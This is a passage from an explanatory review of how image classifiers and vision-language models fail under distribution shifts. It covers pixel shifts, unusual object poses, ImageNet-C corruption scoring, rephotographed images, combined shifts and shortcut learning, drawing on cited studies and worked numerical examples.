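After blurring, the two sampled signals have the same total, but in the last row they no longer do. Deep networks apply a nonlinear step between convolutions, often one that sets weak responses to zero, and this step can bring back the sharp detail that the blur removed. Whether it does depends on the network's learned parameters, so blurring doesn't guarantee that the totals will stay equal.

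Sensitivity to small shifts builds up over many layers. The InceptionResNetV2 network subsamples by a factor of 60 in each direction, so only about one shift in 3,600 is certain to leave the result unchanged. When Azulay and Weiss trained classifiers on the output of early layers, a one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5% of the answers, but the share rose when they used deeper layers.

### Photographers' habits

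A network could still learn from examples that position does not matter, and developers encourage this by training on randomly placed crops of each picture. According to Azulay and Weiss, this works only for pictures that resemble the training data, and photographers' habits make those data very uniform. Almost all the ImageNet pictures of Tibetan terriers, for instance, are close-ups with the dog's face in the centre. A network can label all of them correctly without learning to recognise a small terrier in a corner.

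To test this, Azulay and Weiss used the internal features of a ResNet-50 to measure how similar each of 1,000 test pictures was to its ten nearest training pictures. They then shifted the pictures by one pixel using the cropping method. The predicted label almost never changed for the most typical pictures, but it changed nearly 30% of the time for the least typical. A one-pixel shift is therefore a problem mainly for pictures that are already unusual. The result also answers much of the objection about black borders, because cropping doesn't add any.

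Familiarity also matters for much newer systems. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tested vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, on characters shown at different sizes. The models were nearly perfect on Times New Roman and handwritten English but much worse on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many less familiar scripts.

### Remedies and newer models

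With Zhang's blurring, a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time for shrunken pictures and up to 20% of the time for the least typical cropped ones. Azulay and Weiss also built a network with no subsampling. It was completely insensitive to shifts and about as accurate as a comparable ordinary network, but it worked on the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10, and larger images seemed to require too much computation.

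A later design, *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), applies the same signal-processing ideas to a vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches and compares them with one another. The test used random cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image re-enter on the other. These shifts changed the predicted label for 16.3% of ImageNet images in the ordinary version and 0.8% in the redesigned version, which had almost the same accuracy.

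When a real camera turns slightly, a strip of the scene leaves the picture and a new strip enters. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, imitated this by moving a 224-pixel window across a slightly larger image. They used 1,000 ImageNet pictures in which the main object stayed in view. The models included OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on two billion captioned pictures, and DINOv2, which learned from a very large collection of unlabelled pictures.

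They used each model's internal representation to find a picture's closest match among 1,300 others of the same class, and found that for about 40% of the pictures, at least one one-pixel shift changed the match. Matching a different photograph of a golf ball is not a classification error, and the labels were much more stable. A random one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's label for 2.4% of the pictures, and at least one such shift changed it for 6.6%.

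Two studies of vision-language models also report both kinds of figure. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, used cyclic shifts to move pictures sideways by 4 to 16 pixels and asked the same question about each version. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, also used cyclic shifts in a similar test of Qwen3-VL and other models.

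| Model | Shift | Answers changed by a random shift | Pictures for which some shift changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | One pixel, realistic | 5.5% | 13.6% |
| OpenCLIP | One pixel, realistic | 5.6% | 14.6% |
| DINOv2 | One pixel, realistic | 2.4% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Cyclic | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4–16 pixels, cyclic | 7% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 4–16 pixels, cyclic | 8% | 19% |

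The rows are only roughly comparable because the tasks differ. The first column of percentages applies to a single photograph, which shows its subject in one position, more or less at random. A video camera that drifts slightly passes through many positions, so its chance of producing a changed answer at some point moves towards the percentage in the second column. GPT-4o was given eight shifted versions of each picture. If each version had independently changed the answer 8% of the time, about 49% of the pictures would have been affected, but only 19% were, because the changes were concentrated in certain pictures.

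Changed answers can be corrections as well as new errors. In Wani and colleagues' test of Qwen3-VL-2B, shifts turned 694 right answers into wrong ones and 618 wrong answers into right ones, a net loss of only 76 right answers. Larger models were more accurate but no more stable.

Shifman and Weiss offer a remedy that needs no retraining. Their program scores every possible crop of an image with a fixed formula and passes only the highest-scoring crop to the network. After a small shift the same crop usually still wins, so the network receives exactly the same pixels. If the formula is equally likely to favour any crop, the share of pictures that no shift of up to Δ pixels can affect is at least

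((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²

where n is the width of the image and k the width of the crop. For 140-pixel crops from 224-pixel images, this comes to (83/87)², or 91%, for one-pixel shifts, but only 42% for shifts of up to nine pixels. In practice, the share of pictures for which some one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's label fell from 6.6% to 1.2%, and accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%. The method handles only whole-pixel shifts, and it does nothing about a camera that moves around an object.

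### Searching inside the training range

In all these tests, the altered picture might lie slightly outside the training data. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, ruled this out by generating their own images. They rendered about half a million training pictures from 3D models of 440 objects in 11 categories. Ten numbers set the camera's position, the point it faced, which way was up, and how wide its view was. Another eleven set the position, direction, size and colour of each light. The researchers chose all these numbers at random, using the same fixed ranges for training and test pictures, so no category appeared from an unfamiliar viewpoint. A uniform surface material and a constant background removed other clues.

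On new random pictures of the same objects, a ResNet was right 75% of the time, a network with Zhang's blurring 82% and a vision transformer 58%. Madan and colleagues then looked for errors close to pictures that the network had classified correctly:

1. The search program starts from the camera settings of a correctly classified picture.
2. It draws a batch of slightly different settings, renders a picture from each and runs the network on them.
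3. If the network gets one wrong, the search stops.
4. Otherwise the program picks out the settings that came closest to causing an error and draws the next batch around them. It gives up after 15 rounds.

When the search moved the camera, it found an error close to the starting picture for 71% of pictures with a ResNet-18, after an average change of only 1.83% of the camera's range. When it changed the lights instead, it found errors for 42%, with an average change of 6.52%. The vision transformer failed more often, at 85% for the camera and 65% for the lights. Blurring lowered the ResNet's camera rate to 45% but left its lighting rate almost the same, at 40%. Each rate is an average over ten repeats, each using only 20 pictures.

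The ResNet failed on 25% of the random test pictures. The search results are not failure rates in use, because the program may have to render many pictures to find one error. They are also less surprising given the 25% rate, since a setting that causes no error will often be near one that does.

Madan and colleagues plotted the misclassified test pictures by camera position, direction, tilt and field of view, and saw no clear pattern. Errors were not concentrated in upside-down objects or odd angles, which people find harder. They judged this by eye, and their networks had trained equally on every view, unlike networks that learn from ordinary photographs.

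A simpler experiment suggests how a network can classify almost all points correctly and still make errors close to them. Madan and colleagues trained networks to separate two groups of random points, each described by 20, 100 or 500 numbers. The networks were right on more than 99% of new points, but unless the training set was enormous, the search found an error near almost every point they had classified correctly. Preventing this took about 100 times as much training data with 100 numbers as with 20, and with 500 numbers, ten million examples were not enough. The errors lay close to the edge of each group, in a region so thin that random test points hardly ever landed there. Adding 20,000 of the errors to the training data did not make the search less successful.

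Madan and colleagues believe the same explanation holds for pictures of objects, but they could not check this directly because the border between two object categories is hard to locate.

### Objects in unusual poses

Large changes of viewpoint have a much clearer effect than small ones. *What DINO saw* (2026) used DINOv2 to label the parts of a picture and measured how well the labelled regions overlapped with the correct ones. A cyclic shift barely changed the score, from 0.762 to 0.760, but rotating the picture by 90 degrees lowered it to 0.456.

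Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, rendered 30 traffic-related objects, such as a school bus and a fire truck. The Inception-v3 network was right 83% of the time when the objects were upright and seen from common angles, but its median accuracy across the objects was 3.09% when their poses were completely random. Rotating an object by as little as 8 to 10 degrees from a pose the network had recognised could cause an error.

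The 3% figure comes from random poses, with every orientation equally likely and the object anywhere from right in front of the camera to far away. Poses in real photographs are not distributed this way. Most correct answers were for nearby objects, so some of the failures were due to small size rather than angle. Making the light brighter or darker typically changed accuracy by only 2.3 points, but accuracy was already near zero and could hardly have fallen further.

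Training on more data reduces the problem. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) tested 38 networks on 17 objects, each rotated around one axis at a time. Compared with nearly upright views, accuracy fell by 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points, with an average of 29.5, and was lowest at a rotation of 90 degrees. The network with the smallest drop was large and had been trained on 300 million pictures with heavy artificial distortion, including rotation. In *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*, Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2022) changed one feature of a simulated kitchen scene at a time, such as an object's pose, size or viewing angle. They too found that larger networks and more varied training data helped, although performance still fell sharply.

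People easily recognize objects in unusual poses if they have time to look. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed 24 people and several models the same rendered objects and asked them to choose between two names for each, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Viewer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
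| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the networks, since the researchers chose nearly half of the unusual poses because they had fooled another network, EfficientNet. On the other unusual poses, the five vision networks averaged 80% and people still scored close to 100%. With rotations of only 10 degrees, the networks scored between 91% and 100%, so large rotations caused most of their errors. People who saw a picture for 40 milliseconds made about as many errors as the networks, but on different pictures. Gemini nearly matched people on this test, though the reason is unclear.

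Accuracy drops much less on real photographs than on these rendered poses. Abbas and Deny also tested networks on pictures that people had taken while walking around everyday objects. Across their networks, accuracy on these was 5.2 points lower than on ImageNetV2 pictures of the same kinds of objects. Accuracy on ImageNetV2 was already 10.4 points lower than on ImageNet, so the unintended change in how people selected pictures lowered accuracy about twice as much as the further change to walk-around views. The photographers probably missed many of the strangest angles, and the collections differ in other ways. If the whole 5.2-point drop came from views as difficult as the rendered ones, such views would make up about 18% of the pictures. Four networks trained on very large datasets did nearly as well on the walk-around pictures as on ImageNetV2.

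## Image corruptions from slight to severe

Noise, blur and fog are easier to rank from slight to severe than changes in an object's pose, because a program can add a little or a lot of each to the same picture, while a pose can change in many directions. Experiments with these corruptions can measure how a network's failure rate rises with severity. Finding which severities cause the most failures also requires knowing how often each one occurs, and the usual scores leave that out.

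### ImageNet-C and its score

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard test of robustness to image corruptions. It applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet test images, each at five severities. The corruptions include three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four weather and daylight effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital changes (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage developers from training on these corruptions because they want to measure how well networks cope with kinds of damage they have never seen, which people do well.

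Fog usually hides more of an object than a change in brightness does. To make the corruptions comparable, the score divides each network's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. For one corruption, the corruption error is

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

where E₁ to E₅ are the network's error rates at the five severities and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over all 15 corruptions. Lower is better, and AlexNet itself scores 100%.

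Suppose a network's error rates in fog are 22%, 25%, 33%, 60% and 80%, and AlexNet's are 56%, 63%, 70%, 77% and 84%. The sums are 220 and 350, so the corruption error for fog is 220/350, or 63%. If the other 14 corruption errors average 78%, the mCE is (63 + 14 × 78)/15 = 77%.

That is close to ResNet-50's real score of 76.7%. On clean pictures, ResNet-50 makes only 55% as many errors as AlexNet (23.9% against 43.5%), so it loses part of its advantage when pictures are corrupted. It keeps nearly all of that advantage under changes in brightness (57% corruption error) but little under frosted-glass blur (89%). Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculate a relative version, which subtracts each network's clean error rate from its corrupted ones before dividing. By that measure, many later networks did worse than AlexNet. Newer networks made fewer errors on corrupted pictures mainly because they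 made fewer errors on all pictures.

### What the average leaves out

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy under corruptions, weighted by roughly how often each occurs in the real world. Their score, however, weights all 15 corruptions equally and adds up the five severities as if they were equally common. It also reduces the whole curve to one number. In the table below, network A is from the fog example, and network B has the same corruption error but a much flatter curve.

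| Fog severity (invented figures) | Assumed frequency | Network A errors | Network B errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 22% | 40% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 42% |
| 3 | 10% | 33% | 44% |
| 4 | 4% | 60% | 46% |
| 5 | 1% | 80% | 48% |
| Average, equal weights | | 44% | 44% |
| Average, assumed frequencies | | 26% | 41% |

If most fog is light, network A makes far fewer errors in use. Network B does less harm only if each failure in the thickest fog is more than about 49 times as bad as any other failure. A buyer cannot use the corruption error to choose between them.

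*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) adds six camera and transmission faults to four standard corruptions, and cautions that different types may not be equally difficult at the same severity level. *SwordBench* (2026) omits severity 5 of ImageNet-C because the damage often hides the object. A wrong answer on such a picture may reveal nothing about the network, since a person might not recognise the object either.

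### Flips, resampling and a reweighted score

How bad an image looks can be a poor guide to how much it harms a model's performance. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested vision-language models on 49 kinds of image alteration. Forty-two came in low, middle and high strengths, and the other seven, such as flipping the image, were either applied or not. The main results are averages over nine models on 869 questions from MMBench, a multiple-choice test on which the models lost 46.7 points without the images.

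Severe darkening lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points, while the weakest glass blur, which is hard to notice, lowered it by 8.1. Mirroring the picture lowered accuracy by 6.9 points, and turning it upside down lowered it by 10.3, more than the strongest version of 39 of the 42 graded alterations. Some of the drop from flips may be an artefact of the scoring, because a flip changes the right answer to any question about left and right or up and down, and the test kept the original answers.

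Stronger alterations reduced performance more overall. At low strength, performance fell by at most one point in 304 of the 378 combinations of model and alteration, and by more than ten in only two. At high strength, it fell by more than ten in 38. How severe an alteration looks is a misleading guide to its effect mostly when one compares different kinds of alteration. Saxena and colleagues suspect that this is because most of these models divide a picture into patches, and glass blur and resampling disturb the fine structure of each patch, whereas darkening and compression largely preserve it. They did not test this explanation.

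Published scores for the model Gemma 3 12B show how much the choice of weights matters. Upsampling here means a change of resolution that leaves interpolation artefacts.

| Points of accuracy lost by Gemma 3 12B | Low | Middle | High | Equal weights | Weights of 90%, 9% and 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 10.7 | 8.2 | 5.5 | 8.1 | 10.4 |
| Upsampling | 2.5 | 15.2 | 32.1 | 16.6 | 3.9 |

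If slight, moderate and strong cases are weighted equally, upsampling is twice as damaging as glass blur. If 90% of cases are slight, 9% moderate and 1% strong, glass blur is more than twice as damaging as upsampling. Glass blur still does more damage if slight cases make up as little as about 52% of the total, provided moderate cases remain nine times as common as strong ones. These comparisons assume that the two corruptions are equally common, which nobody has established.

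Under the same weights, slight cases of upsampling account for 57% of the total accuracy loss from upsampling and strong cases for 8%, even though a single strong case lowers accuracy about 13 times as much as a slight one.

Unusually, glass blur does the most harm at its low setting. The Qwen and InternVL models show the same reversed order as Gemma. The labels "low" and "high" describe how strong the blur looks to people, which does not match how difficult it is for these models.

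### From one severity to the next

Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) found in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think* that the best network at one severity is often not the best at others, so testing at a single severity is not enough. They added noise to handwritten digits in ten equal steps and trained networks only on clean digits and those at the first step. Besides ordinary training, they tried more than 20 methods meant to help networks generalise. For each method, they chose the three networks that did best at step 4 and tested them at steps 5 and 6.

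| Network and training method | Accuracy at step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-50, spectral decoupling | 97.8% | 92.4% | 76.5% |
| Small network, CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |
| Small network, Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |

The two kinds of ResNet-50 were practically tied at step 4 but 22 points apart at step 6. At step 6, the ordinary networks had a spread of 14.6 points either way. The small networks varied less, and among them the method that was slightly worse at step 4 was clearly better at step 6.

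These drops are much steeper than most of the declines Lohn reported. The steps are large. By step 4, the noise already has a standard deviation of 0.32 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Li and colleagues also offer a reason for the sudden fall. Maps of what the networks responded to suggest that ordinary training favours small local details of a digit, which work well until the noise covers them, while CAD relies more on the digit's overall shape.

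Training a network on severely shifted data sometimes protected it against every milder degree of shift, but in other cases it did little or even lowered accuracy under milder shifts. CLIP models adapted to a new task could be nearly perfect on clean data, yet a very mild shift of a kind rare in their original training hurt them disproportionately compared with networks trained from scratch.

Li and colleagues only needed to put their shifts in order. Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, define a size for them. Let T be the region of possible images that the training data cover and S the region that the shifted data cover. The intensity of the shift is

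I = 1 − |T ∩ S| / |S|

If a fifth of S lies outside T, the intensity is 0.2. Friedman and Chowers used an image generator, which turns lists of random numbers into pictures, and drew the training and test lists from regions that overlapped less and less. The pictures looked much the same to people, but the classifiers' accuracy fell steadily. Training on randomly distorted pictures reduced the drop to around 10%. Doubling the training data made almost no difference.

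If all images in S are equally likely, the intensity I is the share of shifted images that fall outside the training region, whether just outside or far away, so it reflects distance less than its name suggests. It also ignores how often images occur within each region. Two collections can cover the same region, giving an intensity of zero, even when nearly all their images come from different parts of it. Friedman and Chowers acknowledge this, and because the overlap is usually impossible to calculate for real images, they also measure the average distance from each shifted image to its nearest training image.

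Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, used a generator for more recognisable shifts: six kinds of weather or dust and eight styles, such as cartoons and paintings. An adjustable add-on to the generator sets the strength on a continuous scale, so the same scene can have anything from a dusting of snow to a thick cover. They tested more than 40 classifiers and recorded failure points. A picture's failure point is the lowest strength at which the network gets it wrong:

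s* = min{s : f(x(s)) ≠ c}

Failures built up gradually as snow increased. With cartoons, most failure points were near strength 1.5, perhaps because the networks began answering "comic book", which is an ImageNet class. With paintings, a standard vision transformer did better than the other networks at low strengths and worse at high ones.

The method has two weaknesses. Generated pictures differ from photographs, and a ResNet-50 classified only 74% of them correctly before any shift. A failure point also records only the first error, so it would not show that a network recovers at a higher strength, as Gemma partly does with glass blur.

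### Photographs of screens and prints

Real cameras damage pictures in ways that software may not imitate well. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, tested 44 classifiers on ImageNet pictures that other researchers had rephotographed, from a screen under 54 conditions and from paper under 162. They called a condition mild if the classifiers' average accuracy was 40% or more, severe if it was between 20% and 40%, and extreme if it was below 20%.

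The failure rates below cover only pictures that a classifier labeled correctly in their original form, so the new photograph caused the errors. The failure shares are rough calculations that assume every condition is equally common.

| Tier | Screen: conditions | Failure rate | Failure share | Print: conditions | Failure rate | Failure share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 44 | 17% | 48% | 51 | 36% | 16% |
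| Severe | 5 | 68% | 22% | 25 | 65% | 14% |
| Extreme | 5 | 91% | 30% | 86 | 96% | 71% |

Mild conditions produce nearly half of the failures on screens but only about a sixth on prints, mainly because the print collection contains many more extreme conditions. The experimenters chose the conditions, so neither share shows where failures would concentrate in ordinary use. Failure rates are expected to rise from tier to tier because the tiers are defined by accuracy.

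Wei and colleagues then tried to predict which pictures would fail, so that testers could photograph those first. They made 18 artificially corrupted versions of each picture, using nine corruptions at severities 2 and 4, and averaged the probability that the classifier gave to the right answer. The 20% of pictures with the lowest averages included 67% of the failures under mild screen conditions and 45% under mild print conditions. Ranking by the classifier's confidence in the original picture instead found 58% and 36%, and a random choice would find about 20%.

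The risk of failure depends largely on the individual picture. When Wei and colleagues gave each picture the score of another picture of the same class, the scores lost most of their predictive power. Similarly, in the one-pixel results, changed answers clustered on certain pictures. A developer can therefore find many failures under mild shifts in advance by damaging pictures artificially, which takes little compute.

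Under extreme print conditions, the ranking was barely better than chance. Even a perfect ranking could not have saved much work, because when 96% of pictures fail, testing a fifth of them can find only about a fifth of the failures.

### Which improvements carry over

Artificial corruptions would be more useful if training that helped with them also helped with real shifts. Taori and colleagues had found only a weak link between robustness to corrupted pictures and robustness on ImageNetV2. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2020) looked at other real shifts and found that whether such training helps depends on the shift.

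The Many Faces of Robustness tested networks on 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr. Every type of method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs, including using larger networks, training on more data and training on varied distortions. Training on distortions also improved accuracy on the renditions in ImageNet-R. The most effective combination was AugMix, which mixes simple alterations, and DeepAugment, which passes pictures through an image-processing network whose internal values have been deliberately disturbed. Together they lowered a ResNet-50's error rate on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%, while its error rate on ordinary photographs of the same classes stayed at about 8%.

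The same methods barely helped when the pictures came from a different country. The researchers trained networks to recognise types of business from 200,000 Street View pictures of storefronts in the United States, Mexico and Canada.

| ResNet-50 training | Renditions: errors | Storefronts, same region: errors | Storefronts, France: errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9% | 27.2% | 56.7% |
| With speckle noise | 62.1% | 28.5% | 57.4% |
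| With artistic styles | 58.5% | 29.9% | 59.3% |
| With AugMix | 58.9% | 26.6% | 55.4% |
| With DeepAugment | 57.8% | 30.5% | 59.1% |

Pictures from an older camera raised the ordinary network's error rate only to 28.6%, and pictures from earlier years raised it to at most 28.3%, but pictures of storefronts in France doubled it. Such storefronts are common in France, so a system used there would face this shift constantly. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that training on distorted images makes networks less dependent on texture, which helps with blur and paintings but does not teach them unfamiliar architecture. In a further test on clothing, which varied size, viewpoint, zoom and how much of a garment was hidden, no method added much effective robustness.

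### Random noise and deliberate attacks

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, show that adversarial attacks, which are rare and precise, are closely connected to random noise, which is common and has no target. They treat a picture as a point with one coordinate for each colour value, and start with the simplest case, in which a flat boundary separates right answers from wrong ones.

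1. The clean picture lies at a distance d from the boundary.
2. Gaussian noise moves every coordinate by a random amount with standard deviation σ. Only movement straight towards the boundary matters, and that part of the noise also has standard deviation σ, however many coordinates there are.
3. The network errs when this part exceeds d. The probability is μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve to the left of z.

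Rearranging gives the distance to the nearest error:

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

If σ is 0.1 and the network errs on 1% of noisy copies, the boundary is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 away. The noise is much longer than this because it changes every coordinate. Its typical length is σ√n, where n is the number of coordinates. A 224 by 224 colour picture has 150,528 coordinates, so the noise has a length of about 39. An attacker who changes the picture directly towards the boundary can therefore cause an error with a change about 170 times smaller than noise that causes one only 1% of the time.

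The formula also shows why such attacks are hard to prevent. To move the boundary to a distance of 0.5, a developer would have to reduce the error rate in this noise from 1% to about three in ten million.

Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the prediction on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then used an attack to search for the nearest error. Most distances were close to the prediction. In one example, 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph were classified as "miniature poodle". A flat boundary would put the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that searched for any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about ten times closer than the prediction for poodles.

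A weaker theorem holds for boundaries of every shape. If μ is below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The theorem does not bound the distance from the clean picture to an error. A nearby error also need not be common, as in the searches by Madan and colleagues.

The connection is also specific to noise. Training a CIFAR-10 network against attacks made it better at handling noise and blur but worse at handling fog, and lowered its accuracy under the strongest contrast change from 85.7% to 55.3%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network became more resistant to small attacks without improving on noisy images. A network that resists attacks therefore still needs to be tested under ordinary conditions.

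Training a network on noisy images can help much less when the noisy test images are also lightly compressed. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on pictures with Gaussian noise, which raised its average accuracy under such noise from 40.3% to 67.5%. But on the published ImageNet-C files, which are lightly compressed JPEGs, the same training raised accuracy only from 36.6% to 40.3%. At the highest severity, the noise-trained network was right 57% of the time before compression and 10% afterwards, although people can hardly see the difference between the two versions of the images.

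## Several shifts at once

Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network failed when noise and light compression were combined, and tests that change one thing at a time would miss such a failure. The importance of such failures depends on how often several changes occur together and how their effects combine.

### Why combinations are common

A nuisance factor is anything that varies in an input without changing the right answer, such as lighting, position or blur. Suppose pictures have ten nuisance factors, each of which is normal 95% of the time, independently of the others. All ten are normal in 60% of pictures (0.95¹⁰), so 40% have at least one abnormal factor. Exactly one factor is abnormal in 31.5% of pictures (10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹), and two or more are abnormal in 8.6%. That last share rises to 26% with 20 factors and 72% with 50.

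Real factors are correlated. Night, for example, brings darkness, sensor noise and headlight glare together. If each factor is still normal 95% of the time, fewer pictures have any departure than if the factors were independent, but those pictures tend to have more departures. In the most extreme case, all ten factors always depart together, so only 5% of pictures are affected, each with ten departures.

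Although combinations are common, any particular one is rare. Fog and a tilted camera, for example, occur together in only 0.25% of pictures in the independent case. Ten factors with five possible values each can combine in 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, ways, while the standard version of ImageNet has only about 1.3 million training pictures. Developers therefore have to rely on networks to handle combinations missing from the training data.

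### How effects combine

Suppose a network fails on 2% of normal inputs and on 7% of inputs with any one shift. The effects are additive if each further shift adds another five percentage points, so that two shifts give a failure rate of 12%. They are worse than additive if two shifts give a higher rate, such as 30%. A combination is dominated if it is no harder than its hardest shift alone, so the rate stays at 7%.

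| Departures (invented failure rates) | Share of inputs | Additive | Worse than additive | Dominated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| One | 31.5% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Two | 7.5% | 12% | 30% | 7% |
| Three or more | 1.2% | 17% | 60% | 7% |
| Overall failure rate | | 4.5% | 6.3% | 4.0% |
| Failure share of combinations | | 24% | 46% | 15% |

Testing one factor at a time misses little if a single shift causes most of the harm in each combination. If shifts together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects, nearly half of all failures can come from fewer than a tenth of the inputs, and single-factor tests would not reveal those failures.

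A combination of shifts can be harder than its hardest part even when the shifts don't interact, because each causes some failures of its own. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a test of programs that control robots, warns about this. In its most striking examples, robots succeeded 69.6% to 99.2% of the time with each disturbance alone, but only 9.2% to 12.9% of the time with two or three together. Independent failures cannot explain such a large drop, because even three disturbances that each left a success rate of 69.6% would together leave 0.696³, or about 34%.

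### Spurious correlations outweigh other shifts

Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, trained more than 100,000 models to compare single shifts with combinations. They used datasets whose images have several labelled attributes, so they could create shifts by choosing which images to train on. In the simplest dataset, dSprites, the network has to recognise a square, an ellipse or a heart, while the shape's colour, its size and the background vary. The study covers three kinds of shift:

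- In a spurious correlation, nearly all the training squares are red, the ellipses yellow and the hearts blue. One training image in a hundred breaks the pattern.
- In low data drift, some values are scarce in training. There might be only a few red shapes.
- In an unseen data shift, some values are missing from training. There might be no blue shapes at all.

The test images contain every combination of attributes equally often. Jeon and colleagues also combined two or all three of the shifts, applying each to a different attribute. Assigning the shifts to three attributes in every possible way gave 33 cases for each of five datasets. Three collections of real images with naturally occurring shifts (wildlife photographs, satellite images and tissue slides from several hospitals) brought the total to 168 pairs of training and test data.

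The researchers compared 26 methods, including ordinary networks, training on randomly distorted images, and algorithms designed for particular kinds of shift. On average, accuracy fell as the number of simultaneous shifts grew. Spurious correlations were the exception. They were harder than the other two kinds of shift put together, and adding another shift to a spurious correlation barely lowered accuracy further.

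This result comes mainly from two datasets, because the others did not have enough images for a fair comparison. The training sets were also small, with about 1,090 images for dSprites and 227 for CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. Each dataset had only three attributes to shift, all of them already labelled.

The choice of test images matters even more. A network that identifies shapes only by colour gets a third of the dSprites test images right, which is no better than guessing, so a further shift can hardly lower its accuracy. If 90% of the shapes in use still had their usual colours, the same network would be right 90% of the time. Spurious correlations may therefore cause a much smaller share of failures in practice than in a test where every combination of shape and colour is equally common.

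Methods that helped with one kind of shift usually helped with the others. An ordinary ResNet-18 trained from scratch averaged 62.4% on the five controlled datasets, and training on random distortions raised this to about 70%. Algorithms designed to remove spurious correlations averaged 64.7%. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet helped far more, raising the ResNet-18's average to 81.5%.

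Jeon and colleagues also tested seven ready-made models, including CLIP and GPT-4o, without training them on the tasks. The models averaged 82% on the controlled datasets but 32% on the real ones. This gap does not measure how well they cope with combined shifts, because the researchers created those shifts in training sets that these models were not trained on. The gap more likely comes from unfamiliar tasks, such as identifying land use from satellite images. LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, scored 4.6% on the wildlife photographs at first and 91.1% after further training on such photographs.

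The wording of the prompt also made a large difference. LLaVA-1.5 got 49%, 73% or 86% of the dSprites images right, depending on which of three prompts it received. The prompt written for a task was not always the best. The 82% and 32% averages use each model's best prompt, so someone who tries only one prompt could get much worse results.

### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, explain how a network comes to depend on a spurious correlation. A shortcut, in their terms, is a rule that works on data from the training source but fails on data from elsewhere. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures perfectly:

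1. Go by the object's shape.
2. Count the white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars.
3. Go by the object's position.

The network learned the third rule. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when stars and moons could appear in any position. All three rules give the right answers on in-distribution data, so ordinary test accuracy cannot show which one a network has learned. The network's design also affects which shortcuts it can take. Geirhos and colleagues say that a convolutional network could not have used this one.

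Shortcuts often fail on new combinations of familiar things. A network that has mostly seen cows on grassland may not recognise a cow on a beach, although neither cows nor beaches are unusual. A network may also label an empty green hillside as a herd of sheep. People depend much less on the background. Geirhos and colleagues add that very large datasets still contain many shortcuts, so more data of the same kind will not necessarily help.

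Shortcuts probably also explain why spurious correlations dominated the other shifts. A network that has learned to tell hearts from squares by colour hardly uses their shape, so a change of size does little further damage to its answers, even if it makes the shapes harder to recognise.

### Learning the parts and facing the whole

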